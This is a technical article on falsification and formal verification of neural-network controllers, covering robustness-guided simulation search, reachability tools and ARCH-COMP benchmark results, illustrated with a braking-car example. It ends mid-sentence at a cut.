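# Falsification before verification: simulation search and sound proof for learned controllers

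## Learned controllers and the two ways of checking them

A learned controller is a program that steers a physical system using behaviour acquired through training, rather than rules written by an engineer. It is usually a neural network, a function built from layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. Engineers have trained such networks to keep a car at a safe distance from the car ahead, balance a pole on a moving cart and hold a small drone at a set height. A much-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories, such as "strong left", when another aircraft comes near. It originally used lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older avionics, and researchers have approximated them with 45 small networks that need about 3 megabytes.

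In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) point out that the usual aviation standards rest on a complete specification for each software component, which a trained network lacks. Its training data describe the desired behaviour only at separate example points. An engineer can still state a precise requirement for the whole system, namely that the two aircraft must not collide. The two main ways to check such a requirement are falsification, which searches simulated runs for one that violates it, and formal verification, which tries to prove that no run can.

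### The closed loop

Both methods work on a model of the closed loop, the controller and the physical system together. Control engineers call the physical part the plant, and describe it by a differential equation

x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t)),

where x is the state (positions, speeds, angles), u is the command from the controller, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. The controller acts only at fixed intervals. At the start of each control period it reads the current state, computes a command and holds that command constant until the next reading. This arrangement goes by the name of sample-and-hold, or zero-order hold. A run therefore unfolds in turns: the network maps x(0) to a command, the plant moves under that command for one period, the network reads the new state, and so on. Clavière and colleagues add a delay of one period between reading and acting, since a real computer needs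 time to evaluate the network.

Holding the controller's output fixed between updates can change the verdict. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly friendly competition in which four verification tools worked on twelve benchmark systems. One benchmark is a pendulum whose controller updates every 0.05 seconds. Three tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, proved that the pendulum swings into the required range of angles in time and stays there. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously. When the controller is modelled that way, the same network fails, and a simulated run from a corner of the permitted starting states misses the deadline.

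To check whether a controller is safe, one must first define the initial set (all the starting states for which the requirement must hold), the unsafe set (the states that count as failure) and a time horizon. The requirement is that no run from the initial set enters the unsafe set before the horizon. In the ACAS Xu study of Clavière and colleagues, a run starts when the other aircraft crosses a circle of 8,000 feet around the aircraft that carries the controller. The unsafe set contains the states in which the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart. The controller updates once a second, and the horizon is 20 seconds.

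The horizon matters because a state can lie outside the unsafe set even when nothing the controller does can keep the system from entering it later. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car that is already going too fast to brake before an obstacle.

### One run or all runs

A simulation follows the system from one starting state. If the run enters the unsafe set, that starting state is a counterexample and the system is unsafe, although a narrow failure needs a further check because simulators make rounding and integration errors. If the run avoids the unsafe set, it shows only that this one starting state is safe. The initial set is a continuum, so any finite number of runs leaves infinitely many starting states untested. Proving safety from simulations therefore requires some further fact about the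 system, such as a bound on how far apart runs from neighbouring states can drift.

Reachability analysis handles all the runs at once. Its object is the reachable set, meaning every state that the closed loop can enter from the given starting states. If this set and the unsafe set have no point in common, the system is safe up to the horizon. For most systems of interest nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, so the tools compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains it and is usually larger. In the method that Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, built into CORA, each control period takes three steps:

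1. Enclose all the commands that the network can produce from the current set of states.
2. Pair the states with the commands, keeping track of which command belongs to which state as far as possible.
3. Push the paired set through the plant equation for one period, which gives the set of states for the next round.

The guarantee carries over from one period to the next by induction. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, write out the argument for a discrete-time system. At step 0, the computed set equals the initial set. Suppose the computed set contains every reachable state at step k. The tool approximates the true step with a simpler polynomial one and widens the result by a proven bound on the approximation error, so the new set contains every reachable state at step k + 1.

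A tool with this property is a sound verifier, meaning that it returns "safe" only when every run of the model from the given states is safe. To be sound, it must also cover the states between control updates. Clavière and colleagues therefore compute two boxes per period, a tight one for the states at its end and a larger one for all the states reached during it, and they compare the larger box with the unsafe set. Their two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, so head-on they close 1,300 feet in the one second between updates. The collision circle is only 1,000 feet across, so checking only at the updates could miss a collision.

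### Why the enclosure grows

Every control period adds error, because the tool widens the set to keep the method sound and carries that widening into the next period, where it widens the set again. The error also grows faster as the set widens, because a simple formula fits a complicated function less closely over a wider set. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval from −1 to 1. Most current tools rely on Taylor polynomials, which match a function closely around one point. For this function, a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is about 30 million times as wide as the true range. Xie and Alanwar's method fits the polynomial to the whole interval and gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

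A second source of growth operates even when every step is exact. For example, if a state x starts between −1 and 1, the controller returns u = −x/2, and the plant's next state is x + u, then the true state halves at every step. A tool that stores only ranges records that x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, but loses the fact that a high x always comes with a low u. Adding the ranges gives −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true state lies within 0.001 of zero, while the computed range extends almost 58 in each direction.

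*ReachNN* (2019) describes early methods of combining a network analyser with a plant analyser, which passed plain intervals from network to plant and so lost the dependencies between state variables at each control step. *POLAR-Express* (2023) attributes the poor performance of the simple combination mainly to its neglect of the interaction between controller and plant. Later tools carry formulas along with the ranges, so that each command stays tied to the state that produced it. This has helped a great deal but hasn't removed the problem. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) listed the build-up of error over many time steps as an open question, and five years later Sasaki and colleagues still suspect that frequent control updates make the enclosures too loose. Their cart-and-pole benchmark updates the control every 0.02 seconds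 for 10 seconds, so error can accumulate over 500 steps. CORA completed the proof only after its developers shrank the initial set to 40% of its width in each dimension.

So when the computed set overlaps the unsafe set, the overlap may consist entirely of states that no run enters. In one competition benchmark, a drone must climb to a given height and settle there within 5 seconds. JuliaReach returned "unknown", although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. CORA proved the same requirement for the same initial set in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach proved it in just under an hour after cutting the initial set into 1,024 pieces. The drone was safe, but JuliaReach's enclosure was too loose to show it. In a spacecraft docking benchmark, the simulated runs look stable but CORA's computed set blows up. No tool has proved that benchmark for the full initial set, so the system may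 or may not be safe. As Xie and Alanwar put it, "unknown" carries no information, since tools return it for both safe and unsafe systems.

### Why no tool can always answer

For general systems, no algorithm can compute the reachable set exactly and always answer yes or no. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) studies models that switch between a finite number of modes, each with its own law of continuous motion, such as a car that is either braking or coasting. The paper proves that reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even for automata with only a set of clocks and a single stopwatch, a variable that either runs at clock speed or stands still.

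Reachability is also undecidable for neural-network controllers, even with a very simple plant. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) used a single starting state and a plant whose next state is just the controller's command. They built a network that imitates a two-counter machine, a primitive computer with a program and two whole-number counters. The network's three inputs are the current program line and the values of the two counters, and each pass through the network carries out one instruction. The loop reaches the line marked "stop" exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide whether any given two-counter machine halts, which is known to be impossible.

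The construction needs an unlimited number of control steps, but a real safety question usually has a time limit, which helps only partly. According to *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011), a time limit makes the problem decidable for one class of automata if all variables can only increase, but leaves it undecidable if they can also decrease. Allowing a small error helps more. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) proves that, with limits on time and on the number of mode switches, an algorithm can always return either "safe" or "unsafe if the system is altered by at most δ", for any positive δ. However, the worst-case running time grows exponentially, and an "unsafe" answer may be true only of the altered system. In practice, the tools sometimes return "unknown".

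### Search first, then prove

A falsification-first pipeline runs the two methods in sequence. A falsifier searches the initial set for a failing run. If it finds one, a second computation encloses that run in guaranteed error bounds to confirm that the failure belongs to the model and is not a numerical artefact. The starting states where the search found no failure, called the unfalsified remainder, go to a sound verifier, which proves what it can. Where the proof fails, the pipeline can divide the starting states into smaller boxes and try again. The result is a map of the initial set with proved, falsified and unknown parts.

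On most of the competition's benchmarks, CORA first simulates random runs, confirms any violation by reachability analysis, and attempts a proof only if no run fails.

It makes sense to search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, because an unsafe instance can never be proved safe. If even one starting state in the initial set leads to a crash, a sound verifier cannot return "safe" for that set, however long it runs. Splitting the set into smaller boxes does not help, because one of the boxes always contains the bad state. The verifier's work ends in "unknown", when a few simulations might have found the crash in seconds. Falsification also requires less knowledge of the system. According to *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), it requires only the ability to run experiments on the system, in simulation or physically,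 whereas a verifier needs equations that it can enclose.

The two checks can take very different amounts of time. The competition includes two controllers for a double pendulum, each with its own requirement. CROWN-Reach refuted one in 1.2 seconds, with a run from a corner of the initial set, and took 67 seconds to prove that the other met its requirement. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds and almost 14 minutes. The 0.4-second figure somewhat understates the time falsification takes, because JuliaReach's developers had picked the starting point and the tool only confirmed the failure, without searching. If a system is safe, searching first only adds time, but usually not much, and the searcher can set a limit in advance.

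In the ACAS Xu study, Clavière and colleagues ran only the verifier. After about 12 days, it had proved the networks safe for 90.3% of the possible initial states. The verifier alone cannot show whether the other 9.7% contain real collisions or whether the enclosure was too loose to prove them safe. Clavière and colleagues propose running a falsifier on those states as future work.

### A braking example

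The rest of the discussion uses a small example in which a car drives straight towards a wall. The car starts at a distance d between 20 and 60 metres, with a speed v between 5 and 20 metres per second, so the initial set is a rectangle in the plane of d and v. The controller reads d and v once, at the start, and picks a constant braking rate of 5 m/s², which the car holds until it stops. So the closed loop has a single control step, and the horizon is 4 seconds, the time the fastest car needs to stop.

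A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from speed v travels v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres before it stops. The final gap to the wall is therefore

d − v²/10,

and a negative gap is a crash. Real benchmarks have no such formula. Here it gives the true answer for every starting state, so a reader can check the verdict of any tool by hand.

The sound verifier in the example does not have the formula. It overestimates the stopping distance by 10%, using 0.11v² instead of 0.10v², and returns "safe" for a set of starting states only if d − 0.11v² ≥ 0 for every state in the set.

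## How a falsifier searches for a failing run

A simulated run of the braking car ends in either a safe stop or a crash. That outcome alone gives a search little guidance, because about 91% of the starting states in the rectangle lead to a safe stop, and stopping half a metre from the wall counts the same as stopping 30 metres away. Falsifiers therefore give each run a robustness value, which measures by how much the run satisfies the requirement (positive) or violates it (negative). A low positive value marks a near miss, and the search can continue from that run.

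### Writing the requirement as a formula

A tool can compute this number only if the requirement is a precise formula. Most falsifiers use signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, or the closely related metric temporal logic. An STL formula makes a statement about quantities that change over time, such as the gap g between the car and the wall. For the braking car the formula is

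always[0,4] (g ≥ 0),

which reads "at every moment from 0 to 4 seconds, the gap is at least zero". The comparison g ≥ 0 is a predicate, true or false at each moment. "Always" is a temporal operator, and the numbers after it give its time window in seconds.

Every STL formula consists of predicates joined by a few operators, so a tool can compute its robustness value from the values of its parts. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) gives the rules for doing so. Below, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness value of formula φ at time t, and t′ ranges over the window from t + a to t + b.

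| Formula | Holds at time t if | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ c | x is at most c | c − x(t) |
| not φ | φ fails | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both hold | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ holds at every t′ | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds at some t′ | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some t′, and φ holds from t up to then | maximum over t′ of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, ·) from t to t′ |

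"φ or ψ" takes the larger of the two values, and "if φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ".

The computation works from the inside out. The predicate g ≥ 0 is the same as −g ≤ 0, so its value at each moment is simply the gap. For a car that starts 45 metres away at 15 metres per second, written (45, 15), the gap shrinks to 22.5 metres in the 3 seconds before the car stops. "Always" picks the smallest value, so the run scores 22.5. From (30, 20) the gap reaches −10, because the model lets the car carry on through the wall, and the run scores −10. Since the gap never grows, the value of any run is the final gap:

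ρ(d, v) = d − v²/10.

A richer requirement can use "until", for example that the gap stays at 5 metres or more until the speed has dropped to 2 metres per second or less. From (45, 15), once the car stands still, the speed part has the value 2 and the gap part's value has never fallen below 17.5. The formula takes the smaller value, 2, and so compares metres per second with metres as if they were the same unit, which can mislead a search.

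### Falsification as minimisation

Because each run has a number, ρ, finding a crash becomes a minimisation problem. The falsifier varies the starting state and tries to push ρ below zero. In the braking example, the slope can be read off the formula. Reducing the distance by one metre lowers ρ by 1, and at 15 metres per second, increasing the speed by one metre per second lowers it by about 3.

A search that follows this slope from (45, 15) moves to (44, 18), where the value is 11.6. The next step reaches (43, 20), where the speed is at its upper limit and the value is 3. From there only the distance can change. After six steps in all, the search reaches (39, 20), where the value is −1 and the car crashes. A falsifier would normally stop here. If it continued, it would end in the corner (20, 20), where the value is −20, the lowest in the initial set.

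The braking car takes no outside input after the start, so the search has only two numbers to vary. Many systems do take inputs throughout the run, such as a driver's throttle and brake. An input that varies over time has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so falsifiers usually divide the run into segments and hold each input constant within a segment. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the falsification category of the yearly competition that also tests the verifiers. In one benchmark, five cars follow one another for 100 seconds, and the first car's throttle and brake may change every 5 seconds. That gives 20 segments for each of two inputs, or 40 numbers to search over.

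With more segments, a falsifier can approximate more input signals, but it also has a larger space to search. The signal shape can matter more than the choice of optimiser. One competition requirement is that whenever a gearbox shifts into first gear, it must stay there for 2.5 seconds. With freely chosen input shapes, uniform random sampling found a violation in only 1 of 10 attempts, after 923 simulations. With the fixed piecewise-constant format, it found one in all 10, after about 20 simulations on average.

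### S-TaLiRo and Breach

Many later tools build on S-TaLiRo, a MATLAB toolbox from 2011. Its user supplies a model that the computer can simulate, a temporal logic formula, and the permitted ranges for the starting state and the inputs. The tool then repeatedly picks a candidate from those ranges, simulates it, computes the robustness value, and uses that value to pick the next candidate.

Its best-known optimiser is simulated annealing, which makes random moves from the current candidate. It accepts every move that lowers the value and sometimes accepts one that raises it, so that the search can escape a local minimum. The chance of accepting a rise of Δ is e^(−βΔ), so a larger β makes accepting a rise less likely. According to *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022), β is 50 by default, and S-TaLiRo adjusts it at fixed intervals until it finds a counterexample. At β = 50, the search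 accepts a rise of 0.01 about 61% of the time and a rise of 0.1 less than 1% of the time. In the braking example, where values run to tens of metres, it would practically never accept a rise until the adjustment took effect.

S-TaLiRo also offers the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of candidates from a probability distribution over the search space, refits the distribution to those with the lowest robustness values, and draws again. The samples gradually concentrate where runs come closest to failing. A newer Python version, Ψ-TaLiRo, adds Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the runs so far. The model predicts the robustness value across the search space and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The method then simulates where the predicted value is low or very uncertain. The extra computation is worthwhile when each simulation is slow.

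If S-TaLiRo finds a failing run, it returns that run along with its starting state and input. Otherwise, it returns the sampled runs, including the one that came closest to a violation.

Breach, which Alexandre Donzé published in 2010, similarly takes a Simulink model or a set of differential equations, an STL formula and ranges for the parameters. The user can also choose the shape of the inputs, such as constant segments, straight lines or pulses. Other falsifiers use Breach only to compute robustness values.

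One of Breach's optimisers is Nelder–Mead, which doesn't need slopes. With two numbers to search over, it keeps a triangle of candidates and repeatedly flips the worst corner across the opposite side. In the braking example, the corners (45, 15), (45, 18) and (40, 15) have values 22.5, 12.6 and 17.5. Flipping the worst corner, (45, 15), gives (40, 18), with a value of 7.6. Since this is lower than all three, the method tries a point twice as far beyond that side in the same direction, (37.5, 19.5). The value there is about −0.5, so the fifth simulation ends in a crash.

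Breach also offers CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud, then shifts and stretches the cloud towards the better ones. If the low values form a narrow valley, the cloud lengthens along it. The developers of ForeSee, a falsifier built on Breach, use only CMA-ES because in their experience it outperforms the other optimisers.

### VerifAI

Both toolboxes work well when a few dozen numbers describe a run. A controller that steers by camera may read hundreds of thousands of pixels at every step, and most combinations of pixels look like no real scene. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that searches over descriptions of scenes instead. A description might give the position, heading and type of each car on the road. A simulator turns it into images, which the controller reacts to. Dreossi and colleagues call the set of all such descriptions the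 abstract feature space.

The user sets up a simulator and supplies three things:

- a model of the system, including the code of the controller and of any perception network;
- a model of the environment;
- the property to check, as a temporal logic formula, an objective function or a piece of monitoring code.

The user can build the environment model from simple ranges and lists or write it in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language. A Scenic program defines where objects may be and how likely each arrangement is, and each execution produces one concrete scene. Dreossi and colleagues used it to recreate a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a left-turning car hit an autonomous car driving straight. Their program places one car on the centre line of the through lane and another on the centre line of the turning lane. A third car, placed up to half a metre to either side of a chosen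 spot, blocks the view, and a fourth stands 5 to 8 metres behind it. Simulating variations let them determine how early a warning from a "smart intersection" must arrive to prevent the crash.

VerifAI has two samplers that use feedback from earlier runs to choose scenes, cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation. Its samplers without feedback include uniform random sampling and the Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that fills the space more evenly than random draws. Dreossi and colleagues also put simulated annealing in this second group, although its usual form relies on feedback. In the braking example, the first three Halton points are (40, 10), (30, 15) and (50, 6.7), and the eighth, (22.5, 18.3), produces a crash with a value of about −11. Random sampling would need about 11 draws on average to find a crash.

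VerifAI returns the failing runs and an error table, with a row for each counterexample and a column for each feature of the scene. The table can reveal what the failures have in common. In one experiment, a car had to steer round a broken-down car and some traffic cones, using a neural network to estimate the distance to the cones. The falsifier could vary the positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the controlled car. It found that the network overlooks the cones when the car behind them is orange, so the controlled car changes lane too late and crashes. Some of VerifAI's developers later used the tool on a system that taxis an aircraft by camera.

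The toolkit also works on controllers without a camera. Dreossi and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a cart, then varied the starting position and angle and the pole's mass and length. The controller failed in 38 of the 1,000 configurations they sampled.

### Following the slope through the network

All these optimisers treat the closed loop as a black box, so they learn which way is down only by trying. The slope contains far more information, but a tool cannot simply differentiate the robustness value. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, point out that its minimums and maximums put kinks in it. They get round the kinks by replacing it, near the current run, with a smooth distance:

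1. Simulate the loop. Find the critical time t*, when the run comes closest to a violation, and the critical point z*, the nearest point of the set that the formula forbids. S-TaLiRo computes both along with the robustness value.
2. Approximate the closed loop along the run by linear equations, x′ ≈ A(t)x + B(t)w, where w is the outside input. Simulink can supply the matrices A and B.
3. Set a vector λ to x(t*) − z* at the critical time, and follow the equation λ′ = −A(t)ᵀλ backwards to time 0.
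4. Change the starting state by a small multiple of −λ(0), and the input at each time t by the same multiple of −B(t)ᵀλ(t). Cut off whatever falls outside the permitted ranges, and simulate again.

For the braking run from (45, 15), the critical time is 3 seconds. The vector starts as 22.5 for distance and 0 for speed, and after the backward pass it is 22.5 and −67.5. The ratio of 1 to −3 matches the slope from the formula, but the method found it without the formula, using one simulation and one backward pass. The backward pass also gives a direction for every moment of the input, so the user doesn't need to divide the input into segments.

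Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested the method on a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35, while the steam flow may vary only between 3.99 and 4.01. They ran each search 50 times, for 60 seconds each. Random sampling and simulated annealing never found a violation, although each ran about 600 simulations per attempt. When they switched to following the slope after a series of failed samples, both found a violation in all 50 attempts, after an average of 87 simulations for random sampling and 62 for simulated annealing. Following the slope alone from three different constant inputs lowered the robustness value from about 0.2 to about 0.0003, but the search then stalled without reaching a violation.

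This method requires a model that the software can linearise and a network with smooth activation functions, which rules out the popular ReLU networks unless someone extends the method. NExG, a tool by Goyal and colleagues, needs only simulated runs. It uses the sensitivity of the closed loop, which is how much a small change in the starting state changes the state at time t. In the braking example, a car that starts 1 metre closer is 1 metre closer at every later moment, and a car that starts 1 metre per second faster is 3 metres closer after 3 seconds.

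NExG trains a neural network on pairs of neighbouring runs to predict how the starting state must change for the state at time t to move by a given amount. To falsify a requirement, it simulates one run, picks a target in the unsafe set, and finds when the run comes closest to the target. The network then gives the change in the starting state that should close half of the remaining distance. NExG applies the change and repeats, with a fresh simulation every second step to correct the network's errors.

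Goyal and colleagues compared NExG with S-TaLiRo on 20 systems, running each tool 250 times per system. On the simplest system, S-TaLiRo needed 12 simulations on average and NExG needed 3. On four cruise-control problems with six state variables, S-TaLiRo used 145 to 150 of its 150 permitted simulations, and its best runs were still safe on average. NExG needed between 9 and 34 simulations. These counts exclude the simulations used to train NExG's network. Goyal and colleagues say the training doesn't depend on the requirement, so one network can be used for many searches. The test problems also suit NExG, since each involves finding a run that enters a small box at about a given time. The two tools can also be combined. In one case, S-TaLiRo found no counterexample in 100 simulations, but NExG started from S-TaLiRo's best run and found one on its fourth simulation.

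### Searching a simpler stand-in

Another group of tools fits a surrogate, a fast approximation of the whole system, and searches that instead. Because the surrogate is approximate, the tool must rerun every failure it finds on the original model. If the failure does not recur, the run becomes new training data. ARIsTEO, built on S-TaLiRo, uses this approach for models that take hours to simulate once. FReaK fits a linear surrogate, computes its reachable set and solves for the least robust run inside that set.

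Kundu and colleagues use a decision tree, which predicts a run's robustness value from the answers to yes-or-no questions about its starting state and inputs. Their algorithm, DTFal, simulates a batch of random runs, scores them with Breach and trains the tree on the scores. It then picks the end points of the tree with a negative prediction or, if there are none, those with a prediction closest to zero. The answers that lead to each end point define a box in the search space, and DTFal simulates random runs from that box. If none of these runs fails, it adds them to the data and retrains the tree.

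For the braking car, a tree might split on whether the speed is above 17 and then on whether the distance is at most 30. The average value in the box where both are true is about −9, and almost every run from it ends in a crash. This is useful when an engineer wants many counterexamples. On a ground-collision avoidance system for the F-16 fighter, DTFal found one failure with 400 simulations and 50 failures with 500.

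Kundu and colleagues ran DTFal ten times on each of 37 requirements and found violations of 33. Their alternative, which imitates the system with a neural network and then attacks the network, found violations of 14. However, it cannot express 13 of the requirements, so the fairer figure is 14 out of 24. DTFal also needs more simulations than most rivals. For one requirement on the five cars it needed 170 on average, while FReaK needed 3. Kundu and colleagues cite as a strength that DTFal falsified the F-16 system when most tools in the 2024 competition had not. However, they treat a blank in the results as a failure, and in the competition's later reports a blank can mean that nobody ran the test. By 2026 Ψ-TaLiRo was falsifying the same system in every attempt, with a third as many simulations as DTFal.

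### How the methods compare

Eight tools entered the 2026 competition. Each could try a requirement ten times, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Two were new. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, with an agent that chooses the input piece by piece and receives a reward after each piece that contributes to a violation. GLLMPro gives the requirement and the scores of earlier runs to a large language model, GPT-5, which proposes the next inputs.

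The table shows results that Khandait and colleagues report for the fixed input format. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those attempts.

| Requirement | Random sampling | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
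| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 (19) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000, car speed below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| Last two cars regularly far enough apart | 0 | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | no result | 1 (1,387) |

Random sampling does about as well as the guided methods on the second requirement, and ForeSee does worse. Guidance matters on the first and fourth, where random sampling failed in every attempt. The language model needed only one simulation in each of the first two rows, but search probably contributed little. Its prompt contained the original signal names, and anyone who reads "throttle", "brake" and "speed" can guess that full throttle will break a speed limit. It lost this advantage in the third row, where the engine must stay slow while the car goes fast. Ψ-TaLiRo's figures somewhat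 understate its performance, because its optimiser had to share 1,500 simulations among all the requirements of a model.

Khandait and colleagues name no winner. Some tools need hand-tuning for each problem, and few entered every benchmark.

### Where the search stalls

On a flat stretch, small changes to a candidate leave the robustness value unchanged, so the optimiser has no direction to follow. Requirements about gears tend to produce such stretches, because a gear is a whole number and a little more throttle usually does not change it. One of the competing tools, ATheNA, lets engineers blend the robustness value with a score of their own. For the requirements on first and fourth gear, its developers gave the robustness value a weight of zero. Using only their own score, ATheNA needed more simulations than random sampling, averaging 86 and 119 against 21 and 48.

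Requirements that mix scales cause a subtler problem. One gearbox requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 35 miles per hour for the first 4 seconds. To violate it, a run must keep the engine slow and still let the car go too fast. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,500 and the car at 30. By the rule for "if … then", the value is the larger of 500 (from the engine) and 5 (from the car), which is 500. If the car's peak rises to 34, one mile per hour short of the limit, the value is still 500. Making the car faster doesn't lower the value the optimiser uses until the engine's peak drops almost to 3,000.

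ForeSee uses a tree search to pick one part of the formula at a time and lowers the value of that part alone, which avoids comparing the two numbers. In 2026, it needed 108 simulations on average for this requirement, while random sampling needed 157. It needed about half as many as random sampling on two similar requirements, but slightly more on the combination of all three.

The search can also get stuck at a local minimum that is not a violation. Suppose the braking controller had learned to brake at 10 m/s² instead of 5 whenever the car starts at more than 18 metres per second, and the car holds that rate until it stops. A search that starts at (30, 19) and follows the slope would end in the corner (20, 20), where the car now stops exactly at the wall. The value there is 0, which is not a violation, and every small move away from the corner raises it. Yet a car that starts 20 metres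 from the wall at just under 18 metres per second would need 32 metres to stop and would crash. Yaghoubi and Fainekos therefore combined the slope with random sampling, which supplies new starting points.

Their steam condenser is now a competition benchmark, with the same requirement and the same range of steam flow. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when FReaK could choose the shape of the input, it found a violation in all ten attempts, with 45 simulations on average. No other tool found one. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and none of the tools that tried the condenser that year found a violation.

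## When a simulated failure counts as a counterexample

When a falsifier stops with a negative robustness value, the simulator's output violates the requirement. Anyone with the same software, starting state and inputs can usually confirm this by running the simulation again. The mathematical model may still satisfy the requirement, because the output only approximates the run that the model's equations define. Showing that the model also violates it requires a proof that the approximation error is too small to have caused the failure. Calculations on the model alone cannot show whether a physical system, such as a car, would fail in the same way. That requires tests on the real system, or measurements that bound how far it departs from the model.

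A verifier proves properties of the model, so a failing run can contradict a proof only if the model itself fails. A simulated failure therefore counts as a counterexample once someone has ruled out numerical error.

### Integration error

A simulator moves through time in small steps. The simplest method, forward Euler, takes the rate of change at the start of a step and assumes that it stays constant until the end. The simulated braking car therefore travels through each step at the speed it had when the step began, and ignores the braking in between. With steps of h seconds, it goes 2.5h² metres too far in each step. A car that starts at speed v takes v/(5h) steps to stop, so its simulated stopping distance is

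v²/10 + vh/2,

which is too long by vh/2. With v = 20 and h = 0.1, the simulated car needs 41 metres to stop instead of 40. A run from (40.5, 20) ends in a crash with a gap of −0.5, although the car in the model stops half a metre short of the wall.

Integration error can also hide a crash. If the simulator uses the speed at the end of each step, it underestimates the stopping distance by the same amount. A car that starts from (39.5, 20) then appears to stop half a metre before the wall, although it crashes in the model. Better integration methods compute this simple car's motion exactly, but they leave some error on most systems. They often estimate that error and adjust the step size to keep it small, but the estimate doesn't guarantee that the true error stays within any bound.

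Computers also round every number they store. The effect is usually tiny, but it can matter when a controller switches between commands. The earlier variant of the braking controller brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² if the car starts at more than 18 m/s, and holds that rate until the car stops. A car that starts at exactly 18 m/s needs 32.4 metres to stop. If a rounding error pushes the starting speed just above 18 m/s, the computed distance falls to 16.2 metres.

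### Enclosing a single run

A validated run replaces the simulator's approximate numbers with ranges guaranteed to contain the true values. The braking car slows throughout each step, so the true distance lies between what it would cover at the step's final speed and what it would cover at its initial speed. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a car that starts at 20 metres per second travels between 39 and 41 metres. From (38, 20), the final gap is therefore between −3 and −1, so the crash is certain. From (40.5, 20), the gap is between −0.5 and 1.5, so the car may or may not crash. Cutting the step to 0.01 seconds narrows that range to between 0.4 and 0.6, which shows that the apparent crash was an artefact. To account for rounding error as well, a tool rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

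A violation is certain only if the whole range lies inside the unsafe set at some moment. A partial overlap proves neither a crash nor safety.

In *Robustness of Model-Based Simulations*, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2009) applied this idea to models built in design tools such as Simulink. For discrete-time models they used interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, and affine arithmetic, which also records how the ranges depend on one another. For continuous-time models they over-approximated the reachable set. The modelling language Acumen offers both "traditional" and "rigorous" simulation. According to *A Semantic Account of Rigorous Simulation*, the rigorous kind advances in fixed time steps and encloses all the states the system can reach during each step.

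It is not always obvious which model a Simulink run should be checked against. Bouissou and Chapoutot point out in *An Operational Semantics for Simulink's Simulation Engine* that the language has no formal semantics, meaning no precise mathematical definition of what a program does. An engineer must therefore decide whether "the model" means the differential equation behind the diagram or the steps the simulation engine performs.

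Verifiers for learned controllers can produce validated runs with their existing methods, because a single starting state is a very small initial set. In the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, CORA enclosed failing simulated runs this way, and JuliaReach enclosed runs from points its developers had chosen.

One benchmark on which both tools confirmed a failure is a double pendulum, whose two angles and two angular velocities must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. JuliaReach started with all four at 1.3, the highest permitted starting value, and its enclosure showed a violation within 18 control periods of 0.02 seconds. An error tolerance of 0.01 was enough, whereas the tool's safety proof for the other double-pendulum controller used a tolerance of one billionth and split the initial set into 72 boxes. A set that starts as a single point stays thin for longer, so a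 less precise calculation can still place the whole set outside the permitted range.

### Models that move in steps

Integration error disappears when the model itself moves in steps. VerticalCAS, another of the competition's benchmarks, is a collision avoidance system that tells a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. If the other aircraft flies level and h is its altitude relative to the pilot's own aircraft, the next value of h is

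h − c − a/2,

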